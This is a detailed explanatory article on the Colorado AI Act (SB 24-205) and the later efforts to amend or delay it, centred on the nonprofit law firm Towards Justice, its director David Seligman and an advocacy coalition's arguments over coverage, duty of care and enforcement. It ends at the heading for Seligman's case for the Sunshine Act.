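# Towards Justice, David Seligman and the Colorado AI Act

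## Towards Justice, its director and the 2024 law

Towards Justice is a nonprofit law firm in Denver, Colorado, that represents workers in court and campaigns for laws on wages, contracts and consumer rights. From late 2024, the firm and its director, David Seligman, defended Senate Bill 24-205 (SB 24-205), the Colorado AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis had signed on 17 May 2024. The law concerned automated decision systems, meaning software whose score, ranking or recommendation helps a business or agency decide who gets a job, an apartment, a loan or medical care. Towards Justice joined a coalition of labor, consumer, civil rights and privacy groups that fought efforts to delay or weaken the law and also wanted a stricter one.

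SB 24-205 never took effect. The legislature postponed it in August 2025 and replaced it in May 2026 with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### The firm and its cases

Towards Justice's *2017 Annual Report* (2019) dates the firm's founding to 2014. Alexander Hood, who had finished law school in 2010, helped found it and began with individual wage theft cases, according to his Towards Justice staff biography, *Alexander Hood, Esq*. The firm then moved toward class actions, in which a few named plaintiffs sue for everyone in the same position. By the end of 2017 it counted more than 60,000 workers as clients, though most belonged to a single class of current and former immigrant detainees at a private detention center in Aurora, Colorado. They alleged that the center's operator, the GEO Group, made them work under threat of solitary confinement.

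Towards Justice's lawyers often apply statutes written for other purposes to workplaces. In February 2017 they sued the burger chain Carl's Jr. under antitrust law because its franchise agreements barred one franchise from hiring another's workers. Law Week Colorado's *Towards Justice, MLK-inspired nonprofit, fights for workers in court and beyond* credits the suit with leading several fast-food chains to drop such clauses in 2018. Public enforcers presumably deserve some of the credit, since Towards Justice's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) says that they began challenging the clauses around the country soon after the firm filed, and that several chains had dropped them by the end of 2018.

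Two other suits from 2017 are closer to the subject of the AI Act. One was against GoPuff, a convenience store that takes orders through a phone app. Austin Shockley, a delivery driver, alleged that the company illegally classified its drivers as independent contractors, and that after paying for gas and wear on his car he earned less than the minimum wage. He sought unpaid wages and overtime for thousands of drivers.

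In the other suit, Elsie Campo sued Sterling Infosystems, one of the country's largest background check companies, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law on the accuracy of background reports. Campo had applied for a job at Walmart, which bought a report on her from Sterling. She had been receiving her mail at The Gathering Place, a nonprofit center for homeless women. She alleged that Sterling told Walmart she had lived at a "High Risk Residential Facility", and she lost the job. Nothing in Towards Justice's account of the case involves artificial intelligence, but SB 24-205 later addressed the same kind of harm, in which an employer acts on a judgment supplied by a company the applicant has never heard of.

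Alongside its lawsuits, the firm has helped draft Colorado bills on the ethics of arbitrators and on unenforceable terms in standard contracts. In a December 2018 report, the firm, the National Employment Law Project and other groups called on Polis, then governor-elect, to strengthen the state's labor department. Seligman told Law Week Colorado that the firm also litigates for renters and small businesses.

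Seligman was a staff attorney at the National Consumer Law Center before joining Towards Justice, according to the Economic Policy Institute's biography, *David Seligman*. He specialized in forced arbitration, in which contract clauses keep workers' or customers' disputes out of court and often bar class actions. In 2015 he wrote a model act on the subject for state legislatures. It proposed letting workers and consumers bring enforcement actions on behalf of the state, so that companies could not use arbitration clauses to escape state law. At Towards Justice he was litigation counsel, and he argued in a federal appeals court for shepherds who earned between $2 and $4 an hour and alleged that anticompetitive practices had held down their wages. In 2018 he succeeded Nina DiSalvo and became the firm's second director.

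He still held the post when Law Week Colorado profiled the firm during his campaign for state attorney general. He had entered the race in May 2025 (Toomer, 2025, *Attorney David Seligman joins 2026 race for Colorado attorney general*). Jena Griswold won the Democratic primary on 30 June 2026 (Garrison, 2026, *Jena Griswold wins Democratic primary for Colorado attorney general*).

### Which systems the law covered

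The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* placed duties on companies whose software met a series of definitions. The first concerned the decision. A "consequential decision" was one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a Colorado resident received something, or on its cost or terms, in any of eight areas:

- education
- employment
- financial and lending services
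- essential government services
- health care
- housing
- insurance
- legal services

The law covered decisions about cost and terms, so it could have applied to a tenant whom a landlord accepted at a higher rent as well as to one the landlord rejected.

The law covered any AI system that made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in making one. A substantial factor had to assist in making the decision, be capable of altering the outcome, and come from an AI system. The term included any prediction, recommendation or other content about a person that someone used as a basis for the decision. This was a low bar, since an employer who read a ranking of applicants and then chose among them personally would still have been using a covered system if the ranking could have changed the choice.

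The law called such systems "high-risk" but exempted those meant for a narrow procedural task. It also exempted systems meant to detect patterns in past decisions, as long as they were not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without sufficient human review. A longer list of exemptions named ordinary tools such as calculators, spreadsheets, databases and spell-checkers, along with chatbots that answer questions under a policy against harmful content. This list had little effect, because a tool lost its exemption if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one, and a tool that did neither was not high-risk in the first place. Whether or not the system was high-risk, a company offering AI meant to interact with consumers, such as a chatbot, had to make sure they knew they were dealing with AI, unless that would have been obvious to a reasonable person.

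The law targeted "algorithmic discrimination", which it defined as any condition in which the use of an AI system results in unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people on the basis of a protected characteristic. These characteristics included race, sex, age, disability and religion, as well as less usual ones such as limited proficiency in English and reproductive health. Because the definition included "impact", it covered systems that nobody had designed to discriminate. For example, a hiring tool might never see an applicant's race and still reject one group far more often, perhaps because it relied on home addresses. The treatment or impact also had to be unlawful, so a difference in outcomes between groups was not enough by itself. The definition excluded a company's testing of its own system for bias, and the use of a system solely to widen a pool of applicants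 or customers to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

### What developers and deployers had to do

SB 24-205 divided responsibility between the developer, which builds or substantially modifies a system, and the deployer, which uses it on people. In Campo's case, Sterling was roughly the developer and Walmart the deployer, since Walmart acted on an assessment that Sterling supplied.

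From 1 February 2026, both would have had a duty to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The law defines a consumer as any Colorado resident, including job applicants. This duty is weaker than a ban because a company whose system discriminated would not have breached it if the company had taken reasonable steps against the risks it could foresee.

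The developer's more specific duties were mostly about passing on information. It had to give deployers:

- a summary of the kinds of data it had used to train the system
- the system's known limitations and its risks of discrimination
- an account of how it had tested the system and tried to reduce those risks
- instructions for using and monitoring the system

A developer also had to publish a statement on its website about its high-risk systems and how it managed their risks. It had 90 days to disclose the risks of discrimination to the attorney general and every deployer it knew of if its own testing showed that a system in use had caused or probably caused discrimination, or if a deployer sent it a credible report of discrimination. It could withhold trade secrets from these disclosures.

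Deployers had to run a risk management program, judged against recognized standards such as the AI framework of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. They had to complete an impact assessment for each system, or for a group of comparable systems, every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. The assessment covered the system's purpose, data and performance, as well as any foreseeable risk of discrimination and the steps taken against it. Deployers also had to check each year that no system was causing discrimination, and notify the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that one had. They had to publish their own statement on their website.

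The impact assessments and the developers' technical documents were not public. The attorney general could demand them, but the legislature exempted them from the state's open records law.

### What a rejected applicant would have received

A person facing a covered decision had rights at two points. Before the decision, the deployer had to tell the person that it was using a high-risk system, describe the system in plain language, state its purpose and the nature of the decision, and give contact details. If Colorado's privacy law let the person opt out of profiling, the deployer had to mention that too.

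If the decision went against the person, the 2024 law required the deployer to explain the principal reasons, including how and to what extent the system had contributed, what type of data it had processed, and where the data came from. The person could then correct any incorrect personal data and appeal. The appeal had to allow for human review if technically feasible, and the deployer could refuse only if an appeal was not in the person's best interest, for instance because delay might endanger life.

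If an AI system had produced the label in Campo's background report, SB 24-205 would have required Walmart to tell her about the system in advance. After rejecting her, Walmart would have had to explain that a judgment about her address had counted against her and name its source. She could then have corrected the error and asked for a person to review the decision. These rights did not depend on proof of discrimination, so she would have had them even if the error had nothing to do with her race or sex.

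Small businesses had a partial exemption. A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time equivalent employees could skip the risk program, the impact assessment with its yearly check, and the website statement. To qualify, it also had to avoid training the system on its own data, keep to the uses the developer had disclosed, and pass on to consumers any comparable impact assessment the developer had supplied. It still owed the duty of care, the notices, the explanation and the appeal. For example, a twelve-person property manager that screened tenants with a purchased scoring tool would have had less paperwork than a large landlord, but its applicants would have had the same individual rights.

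The law treated insurers as fully compliant if they were subject to Colorado's separate insurance statute and its rules. It treated banks and credit unions similarly if their regulators examined them under AI rules at least as strict as the state's. A company claiming an exemption had to prove that it qualified.

### Who could enforce it

Only the attorney general could enforce SB 24-205. In an enforcement case, if the company had complied with the section of the law that applied to it and with any rules the attorney general had issued, the court would presume that it had used reasonable care. This presumption was rebuttable, so the attorney general could still win, but would have to show that the company had not used reasonable care despite complying.

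The law also gave a company a defense if it found and cured a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) or internal review, and otherwise followed a recognized risk management framework. The company had the burden of proof for this defense.

The law gave individuals no private right of action, so they could not sue over a violation. An applicant who never received a notice or an appeal could complain to the attorney general, who would decide whether to bring a case. People could still bring claims under other laws, such as discrimination claims under existing civil rights law, and companies could not use the presumption against those claims. Campo had been able to sue Sterling herself, on behalf of a class, because the federal statute allowed it. Towards Justice, which had built its practice on class actions, came to defend SB 24-205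 even though it could not have filed a case under it. Seligman's model act of 2015 had taken the opposite approach to enforcement, and the coalition later included the lack of a right to sue among its complaints.

### How the bill passed

The bill went through the legislature in four weeks. Senator Robert Rodriguez led it in the Senate, and Representatives Brianna Titone and Manny Rutinel led it in the House. FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a page that tracks the bill's history, dates its introduction to 10 April 2024. The Senate passed it on 3 May. The House took it up the same day, adopted six amendments between 4 and 8 May, and passed it on 8 May. The Senate accepted the House's version that day.

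The positions in the lobbyist register for those weeks differ from those in the later fight. Consumer Reports was the only client registered in support. Google, Microsoft, Salesforce and Uber registered as "amending", meaning they wanted changes. The Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Technology Association opposed the bill outright. The Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's union federation, and Teamsters Local 455 also registered against it on 12 April, and the teachers' union AFT Colorado followed a day later.

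All three unions changed position in the last days of the session. The AFL-CIO moved from opposing to amending on 4 May and to monitoring on 6 May. AFT Colorado moved to amending on 6 May, and the Teamsters to monitoring on 8 May. None of them registered in support. The state board of the locomotive engineers' union registered its opposition on 3 May and never withdrew it. The entries don't include reasons. The AFL-CIO's first move came on the day a House committee amended the bill, so the amendments may have eased its objections, but the dates alone are not enough to establish this.

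Towards Justice is not among the clients FastDemocracy lists. Its absence is weak evidence of what its lawyers thought that spring, because a group can favor a bill without registering a lobbyist. Its support is on record from December 2024, seven months after the signing.

Polis signed the bill with a letter to legislators that set out his reservations. He wrote that anti-discrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct, whereas this one regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent. The definition did cover unintended effects, but only unlawful ones, and American employment and housing law had for decades allowed claims over neutral-looking policies with discriminatory effects. A company that used reasonable care would also have met its duty whatever the result. Polis also worried about the burden of compliance on a growing industry, and he urged the legislature to rework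 the law before it took effect on 1 February 2026, more than twenty months after he signed it.

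## What the coalition wanted changed, December 2024 to July 2025

On 10 December 2024, Towards Justice and 12 other groups published an open letter asking Colorado lawmakers to keep SB 24-205 and make it stricter. The other Colorado signatories were the ACLU of Colorado, the Colorado Fiscal Institute and three of the unions that had registered against the bill that spring: the Colorado AFL-CIO, AFT Colorado and Teamsters Local 455. Seven national organizations also signed, including Consumer Reports, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC).

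In the letter, which the Consumer Federation of America posted, the groups asked lawmakers to retain the broad definition of covered systems, the notices, the impact assessments, the rights to an explanation and a human appeal, and the attorney general's power to write rules. They also wanted lawmakers to:

- ban the sale or use of discriminatory decision systems
- tell people what a system measures and how, and give them explanations they can act on
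- make companies test whether a system works at all, and whether it risks breaking labor, consumer or civil rights law
- close loopholes, including the rebuttable presumption
- let consumers and local district attorneys go to court

EPIC's *Advocacy groups call on Colorado lawmakers to strengthen the state’s AI Act* (2024) emphasized the ban and the right to sue.

The groups made their case in more detail on 20 December, before a state task force considering changes to the law. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology and Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports presented for the public interest side. Both sat on the 26-member task force, as did Kjersten Forseth, a lobbyist for the Colorado AFL-CIO, while Seligman did not. The coalition's slides, *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*, list Towards Justice as a signatory of the letter, but the arguments in them are the coalition's,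 not Seligman's personally.

Draft wording in the slides would have required notices to tell applicants which personal traits the system assessed, how it assessed them, and why they mattered to the decision. Rejected applicants would have learned, where possible, what they could do to get a different result, as Minnesota's privacy law already provided. The groups thought a company that could not explain a decision in this way should not use the system.

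They also warned the task force against reopening earlier compromises. An early version of the bill had let companies withhold anything they considered "confidential or proprietary". The groups had accepted an exemption for trade secrets only, and companies had to notify the consumer whenever they relied on it. If industry wanted to revisit that compromise, the groups would push to abolish the exemption.

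### A test that companies apply in private

Business groups wanted a narrower definition of "substantial factor", the test for which systems SB 24-205 covered. Champoux (2024), writing on behalf of the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, asked the task force in *Proposals to Improve SB24-205* to tighten that definition and three others. BSA, a trade group for software companies, offered a marked-up text, which the Colorado General Assembly posted. Its edits would have limited the law to systems specifically designed or modified to make consequential decisions, and required a factor to alter the outcome rather than be "capable of altering" it.

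The coalition argued that a "controlling factor" test, or any narrower reading of "substantial factor", would gut the law. It said that people often do not know which companies use these systems on them, and that companies have reasons to keep it that way: the systems are unpopular, secrecy preserves an information advantage, disclosure invites regulators, and a tool that does not work is embarrassing. Companies will therefore probably use any discretion in the definition to avoid disclosure. If a company decides that it need not disclose a system, outsiders will not know the system exists and cannot challenge the decision. The groups called this a catch-22 and concluded that discretion over disclosure amounts to permission to opt out.

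Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for one job and buys software that scores them. A recruiter reads the 40 with the highest scores, interviews six people and hires one. The employer can truthfully say that the score was only one input and a person made the final choice. SB 24-205 would still have applied, because the score assisted the decision and could have changed it. Under a controlling-factor test, the employer's lawyer could conclude that the law did not apply. That conclusion would be wrong for the 360 people whose applications nobody read, since the score alone eliminated them. But they would receive no notice, so they would not know they had a score to complain about.

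A broad definition only partly solves this problem. Its lower threshold takes away the good-faith excuse, but employers would still have judged for themselves whether SB 24-205 covered their software. Catching an employer that knowingly broke the law by keeping quiet would depend on enforcement.

Industry answered that the definitions were too vague to follow. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, wrote to the task force that it was "difficult if not impossible" to define AI rigorously without regulating all consumer software. The group treated the law's long list of exceptions as an admission of this difficulty, and reported that startups feared the law would cover their services even where any effect on civil rights was unclear. Its letter, *Implementation and potential modification of SB 24-205* (2025), is dated 17 December 2025, evidently a slip for 2024.

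This objection has some force, because a company applying the phrase "capable of altering the outcome" has to imagine what would have happened without the software. But the clearest alternative, limiting the law to decisions made without human review, is the one the coalition feared. Ruthie Barko, TechNet's Colorado director, later said her members wanted that limit, according to TSS Colorado's *In a surprise move, legislators kill bill to loosen AI regulations*. The employer with 400 applications would then have a strong claim to be exempt, because a recruiter reviewed the finalists.

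### The evidence from New York City

The coalition's main evidence was a New York City ordinance, Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023. Employers who use automated hiring tools must commission a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias, publish it and notify applicants. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. This is close to a controlling-factor test, and it means two employers could buy identical software but only one would have to audit it.

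For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues enlisted 155 Cornell University students to look for the required documents as job seekers would. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, they found audit reports from 14 and notices from 12. Consumer Reports also emailed the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

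The coalition told the task force that companies had "almost totally ignored" the ordinance, which overstates what Wright and colleagues found. They warned that a missing audit does not prove a violation, because an employer might not use a covered tool, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have sent its notices by email. The students did not submit applications, so they could not have seen notices sent after a person applied. The sample also leaned toward professional jobs. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that other employers had also shied away from them.

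The researchers' conclusion supports the coalition better than the coalition's own summary did. They coined the term "null compliance" for when outsiders cannot tell whether a silent employer is breaking the law or is not covered by it, and they traced the problem to the discretion the city gave employers. Some companies had posted statements that they did not rely solely on automated tools, which is not enough to exempt them from the ordinance. The employer who called its score "only one input" gave the same answer.

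Consumer Reports' *New Research* names the organization as a partner in the study, so one of the groups making the argument had helped produce its evidence. Later findings are consistent with that evidence, though. Gerchick et al. (2025) looked for all audit reports up to early November 2024 and found 44, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. In December 2025, New York's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement. According to his notice, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city agency had trouble identifying violations, particularly when employers did not disclose their use of AI.

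### Reasonable care or a ban

The coalition's second complaint was that SB 24-205 imposed only a duty of reasonable care. It argued in its slides that American and Colorado law prohibit discrimination whether or not anyone took care to prevent it, and that the Supreme Court had said 50 years earlier that discrimination did not require intent. This is probably a reference to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Court ruled against job requirements that disproportionately excluded Black workers and had no proven relation to the work. The coalition inferred that the state was holding software to a laxer standard, even though one biased system could violate the rights of thousands or millions of people.

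Employment discrimination law and the duty of care can treat unintended harm differently. Wright and colleagues describe the usual test, the four-fifths rule, under which a gap warrants investigation if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the comparison group's. Suppose a screening tool passes 50% of the men who apply and 35% of the women, a ratio of 70%. Under employment discrimination law, a rejected woman could challenge the tool without showing that anyone intended the result, and the employer would have to justify it as related to the job. Under the duty of care, the employer could answer that it had tested the tool sensibly and had no reason to foresee the gap.

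The slides went too far in suggesting that intent never matters, since American law also recognizes claims of deliberate discrimination, which require proof of intent. More importantly, the woman in the example could still have brought her case under existing law, where the Act's presumption did not apply. The Act's standard was therefore laxer only in cases the attorney general brought under it. The remaining worry is about the signal the law would send to companies and perhaps to courts.

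Industry groups drew the opposite conclusion from existing law. As early as April 2024, Chamber of Progress (2024) urged senators to strengthen the general civil rights code instead, arguing that a law about AI would ignore discrimination by people offline. It later told the task force that existing protections already applied to algorithms and that legislators could fill any gaps sector by sector. *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024), from the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet, and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, would have defined algorithmic discrimination simply as a violation of existing anti-discrimination laws.

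Both sides therefore agreed that discrimination by software was already illegal. This weakens the case for a new duty of care, and arguably for a new ban, but not the case for disclosure. A woman who does not know that software screened her out has little chance of discovering the gap between 50% and 35%, however strong her legal rights are.

### Enforcement and the cost to small firms

The coalition also thought enforcement by the attorney general alone was too weak. The Act classed a violation as an unfair trade practice but denied consumers their usual right to sue over such practices. The slides described state privacy laws as "woefully underenforced", without giving figures. The groups proposed letting consumers and district attorneys bring cases. They also wanted to narrow the law's protection for companies that cured their own violations, so that it covered only violations that were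 inadvertent, affected fewer than 100 people, and would not have been found with reasonable diligence.

New York City's experience offers some support too. Its ordinance relies on complaints and gives applicants no right to sue, and Wright and colleagues knew of no complaint when they published. The best evidence in Colorado came from Attorney General Phil Weiser, who told senators in May 2025 that the duties on deployers would create "a massive enforcement challenge" for his department (Weiser, 2025, *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*). But he concluded, unlike the coalition, that enforcement should focus on developers, and he suggested that deployers might at first have to disclose only that they used AI.

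Business groups wanted fewer enforcement tools. Champoux proposed to replace the right of appeal with a chance to report concerns to the attorney general, restore a broader opportunity to cure violations, and drop companies' duty to report discrimination by their own systems. These changes would have made the attorney general more dependent on complaints from people who, according to the coalition, often did not know they had grounds to complain.

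The industry's concern about cost was strongest for small companies. Chamber of Progress argued that extensive disclosure would discourage smaller platforms from trying new approaches and reveal business information to competitors. Weiser also called impact assessments costly and wanted startups exempt. The coalition thought the existing exemption for deployers with fewer than 50 employees was already too generous. It noted that other civil rights and labor laws set far lower thresholds, and it wanted no exemption for a small company that used its system on large numbers of people. At the task force's last meeting, on 31 January 2025, Representative Brianna Titone similarly argued that a company's impact mattered more than its size, according to Byte Back. Neither argument solves the cost problem, since a ten-person firm that screens thousands of tenants can do a lot of harm and still have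 nobody on staff who can write an impact assessment.

### What the task force could agree on

The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025), published in February, sorted the proposals by how close the members were to agreement. They appeared to agree on "a handful of relatively minor" changes, which they did not name. They thought they could reach agreement on a more specific list of consequential decisions, the exemptions, the documents developers give deployers, and the timing of impact assessments.

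Agreement on other points depended on wider bargains. The definition of algorithmic discrimination was one, because members disagreed about what companies should have to do to prevent it. They recorded firm disagreement on:

- the definition of "substantial factor"
- the duty of care, and whether to have one
- the small business exemption
- the opportunity to cure violations
- trade secrets
- the right to appeal
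- the attorney general's rulemaking and possibly the law's start date

The task force made no substantive recommendation on the subjects of two of the coalition's three main arguments. Its examples do not include the private right of action, which was central to the third argument.

### The amendment bill of spring 2025

On 28 April 2025, nine days before the session ended, Senator Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored SB 24-205 and chaired the task force, introduced a bill to amend the act. The official record, the Colorado General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025), lists the bill as SB 25-318, but Chamberlin's *Colorado Legislature Fails to Delay Implementation of AI Law* gives its number as 25-218.

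The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25-318* (2025) contained large concessions to both sides. It would have repealed the duty of care and the presumption without replacing them with a ban, adopted industry's approach to defining algorithmic discrimination, and ended the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general. It explicitly created no private right of action. But it also took several items almost directly from the coalition's draft. Impact assessments would have had to consider accessibility, unfair trade practices and violations of labor law. Notices would have described the personal traits a system evaluated and how it evaluated them. A company that could not give accurate notices and explanations would not have been allowed to use the system.

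The bill also split the coverage test in two. Notice and explanation requirements would still have applied where the system was a "substantial factor" in a decision. The risk program, the impact assessment, and the rights to correct data and appeal would have applied only where the system was the "principal basis" of a decision, meaning that no person with authority to change the outcome had meaningfully considered the data. This was a sensible response to the catch-22, since a company could not have avoided disclosure by pointing to a human reviewer.

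For hiring, though, the bill largely undid that protection. Until the end of March 2027, an employer of any size that used a purchased system solely to recruit outside candidates could have been exempt from all of the deployer's duties, including notice. To qualify, it would have had to use the system as the developer intended, keep the system from learning from the employer's own data, and pass on any comparable impact assessment the developer had supplied. The exemption would then have narrowed in stages until, in April 2030, it covered only employers with fewer than 15 workers. The employer with 400 applications could therefore have told its applicants nothing for the first year or more. Even without the exemption, most rejected applicants could not have appealed, because the bill ruled out appeals of decisions in which choosing one person necessarily meant rejecting another.

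At the committee hearing on 5 May, the Colorado Technology Association and the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce still testified against the bill, and TechNet and the Colorado Bankers Association asked for amendments. Jenifer Waller, the bankers' president, feared that banks would have to notify customers every time an anti-fraud system blocked a transaction. She told senators that credit card fraud had reached $275 million the year before, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). Barko objected that the bill gave companies only seven days to cure a violation, and warned that Colorado would be the only state with such a law.

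Forseth testified for the AFL-CIO, which took a neutral position. She complained that labor and its allies had given industry "90% of what they wanted" without satisfying it. Rodriguez had earlier told Colorado Politics (2025) that a draft covered 90% of what the governor sought. Neither figure was a measurement, and Forseth's is hard to reconcile with a bill that included so much of the coalition's wording. The Colorado General Assembly's official *Bill Summary For SB25-318* (2025) lists no witness from Towards Justice.

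Rodriguez had planned to reduce the bill to a short delay, from February to April 2026, but dropped the plan after hearing the testimony. Senator Mark Baisley, a Republican, proposed a delay to 1 January 2027 instead, which the committee rejected by four votes to three. At Rodriguez's request, the committee then killed the bill by five votes to two.

### The dispute over delay

Within hours, Polis and Weiser asked the legislature to reconsider. Denver Mayor Mike Johnston, Senator Michael Bennet, and Representatives Joe Neguse and Brittany Pettersen also signed their letter, according to the Denver Gazette. All were Democrats. They wanted to postpone SB 24-205 until January 2027 so that consumer advocates, businesses and other states could work out a better framework. Two days of the session remained, too few for a new bill. Supporters tried to attach a delay to an unrelated bill, but Chamberlin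 reports that opponents filibustered it until the session ended.

After the session, on 19 May, the Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2025) asked Polis to have a special session consider delaying the act. It also agreed with his support for the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws then before Congress.

Opponents of delay answered in July with a two-page brief, Consumer Reports' *What You Need to Know About Colorado’s AI Law*. It gave the position of "consumer, worker, housing, civil rights, and other public interest groups" but named no signatories, so it is not direct evidence of what Towards Justice thought. The groups argued that companies would have had nearly two years to prepare by February 2026. They accused large technology companies and venture capital firms of shifting their demands during the negotiations while lobbying Congress to block the law, and said a delay would reward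 those tactics. They also wanted the people the law was meant to protect to agree to any changes.

Their own list of changes was shorter than December's. They still wanted clearer notices, fewer loopholes, broader testing and an end to the presumption, but they no longer asked for an outright ban on discriminatory systems. On enforcement, they would accept either a private right of action or more money for the attorney general. They cited the exemption for small deployers, the attorney general's exclusive authority and the defense for companies that cured violations as proof that the law was easy on business, although the coalition had criticized all three seven months earlier.

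The point about two years of preparation was only partly fair. Companies had known the statute's text since May 2024, but the attorney general had not yet written the detailed rules. The governor and the sponsor had also both promised to revise the statute, so a company that waited for the final version was not necessarily stalling.

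## The August 2025 special session

On 6 August 2025, Polis called legislators back to Denver for a special session on the state budget and put SB 24-205 on its agenda. A federal tax law signed in July had reduced Colorado's revenue, and his budget office projected a deficit of $783 million. In his order, which the Colorado Senate's *Senate Journal* (2025) reprints, he tied the AI law to the budget by saying that state agencies would have to spend nearly $5 million a year to comply with it, starting that fiscal year. He also cited high costs for local governments and businesses, and asked legislators to simplify the law and consider postponing it.

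The calendar was probably a better reason to take up the law in August than the $5 million, which was less than 1% of the deficit. The next regular session would not open until 14 January 2026, less than three weeks before the law was due to take effect on 1 February. Wilson reported in *At least 4 bills to reform sweeping AI law expected* that Polis wanted the matter "settled sooner rather than later". Rodriguez thought it should not be handled in a session of a few days. He told The Colorado Sun that he had been ready to negotiate all summer and take up a bill in January.

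Other elected officials sided with Polis. On 5 August, Weiser told a broadband conference that the law was "really problematic" and "needs to be fixed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *State AG Warns Colorado AI Bill Could Drive Innovation Out of State* (2025). He complained that nobody had consulted him before it passed. But he had also led a bipartisan group of attorneys general against the proposed federal moratorium on state AI regulation. The mayors of Denver, Colorado Springs and Aurora also asked legislators to stop the law from taking effect in its existing form.

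### Four competing bills

MultiState's *Lawmakers to Decide the Future of Colorado's AI Law* (2025) compares the four bills that legislators introduced. The table shows each bill as introduced and its outcome.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Effect on SB 24-205 | Start date | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 25B-004, the AI Sunshine Act | Rodriguez, Titone, Bacon (Democrats) | Replace it with disclosure, a right to correct data, and joint liability | 1 February 2026 | Became a delay to 30 June 2026 and passed |
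| HB 25B-1008 | Lindstedt, Carter, Amabile (Democrats), Frizell (Republican) | Replace it with notices about AI that talks to people, and confirm that existing law covers AI | 1 January 2027 | Became a delay to October 2026 and did not pass |
| HB 25B-1009 | Weinberg (Republican) | Limit it to employment and public safety, and exempt businesses with under 250 employees or $5 million in revenue | 1 August 2027 | Died in committee, 21 August |
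| SB 25B-008 | Baisley (Republican) | Repeal it and confirm that existing law applies whatever the technology | 1 January 2026 | Died in committee, 21 August |

Business groups and the Polis administration favored HB 25B-1008, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Its main notice requirement applied to systems that communicated with a person by text, audio or images in order to provide or deny something such as a job or a loan. A chatbot that interviewed applicants would have had to identify itself and its developer, but software that scored applications without communicating with the applicants would not. The bill therefore did nothing about the secrecy that most worried the coalition.

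EPIC (2025) objected that HB 25B-1008 "merely reiterates existing law". This was a little unfair, because the bill would have let people file discrimination complaints against developers in certain circumstances and required companies selling AI to public agencies to cover the agencies' costs if the product broke the new rules. Its sponsors therefore accepted some liability for developers.

### What the AI Sunshine Act kept and dropped

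*Senate Bill 25B-004*, as Rodriguez introduced it, kept SB 24-205's eight areas of decision, notice before a decision, right to correct personal data, disclosure rule for chatbots and grant of rulemaking power to the attorney general. Like SB 24-205, it created no private right of action.

It dropped the duty of care, the rebuttable presumption, the risk programs, the impact assessments, the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general, and the right to appeal to a human. These concessions were large but not surprising. Andrews reported in *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session* that David Stauss, a privacy lawyer, had expected civil society groups to give up the right to appeal and the duty to report, and to accept a weaker duty of care.

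In return, the bill would have covered more systems and more companies. It would have replaced the "substantial factor" test with one that covered any decision in the eight areas that software "made, informed, or influenced". This would have settled the coalition's argument with industry in the coalition's favor. It also had no exemptions for small deployers, insurers or trade secrets.

The notice had to name the developer, the product and its version, and the stage at which the deployer would use it. Within 30 days of using the system, the deployer had to list the types and sources of personal characteristics the system had processed, and the 20 characteristics that had most influenced its output. SB 24-205 had required explanations only for people who were turned down, but under the Sunshine Act, the employer with 400 applicants would have had to give this list to all 400, including the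 person it hired.

Rejected applicants would still have lost something. The list would have shown them which characteristics mattered but not necessarily how, so someone who saw "home address" might not have known whether it helped or hurt. More seriously, the bill did not require a deployer to reconsider a decision after correcting the data. If an AI system had produced the label in Elsie Campo's background report, she could have had the label corrected, but Walmart could still have refused to hire her.

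The largest addition was joint and several liability, under which a person with a valid claim against two parties can collect the full amount from either. Colorado law generally makes each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault. The bill set that rule aside for any "violation of law facilitated by" a deployer's use of a system. If a court had awarded an applicant $100,000 because a screening tool unlawfully excluded women, she could have collected all of it from the tool's developer, even if the employer had gone bankrupt.

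To escape joint liability, a developer would have had to prove that:

- the deployer had misused the system, and the misuse had led to the violation
- the developer had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the misuse, through its contracts or otherwise
- the developer had neither intended the misuse nor been able to foresee it, or had specifically forbidden it in its disclosures

Careful testing would not have protected a developer whose customer had used the system as intended. In this respect the bill was harder on developers than SB 24-205, even though it dropped the duty of care. It also partly addressed the coalition's complaint about "reasonable care", because the developer would have shared liability under whatever standard the existing law set.

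People can already bring private lawsuits under many discrimination and consumer laws, and the bill would probably also have given them a second defendant, often a richer one. Developers could have argued that the clause ruling out a private right of action prevented this. But the prospect of a second defendant helps explain why a firm that brings class actions would back a bill that gave it no new right to sue.

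### Seligman's case for the bill

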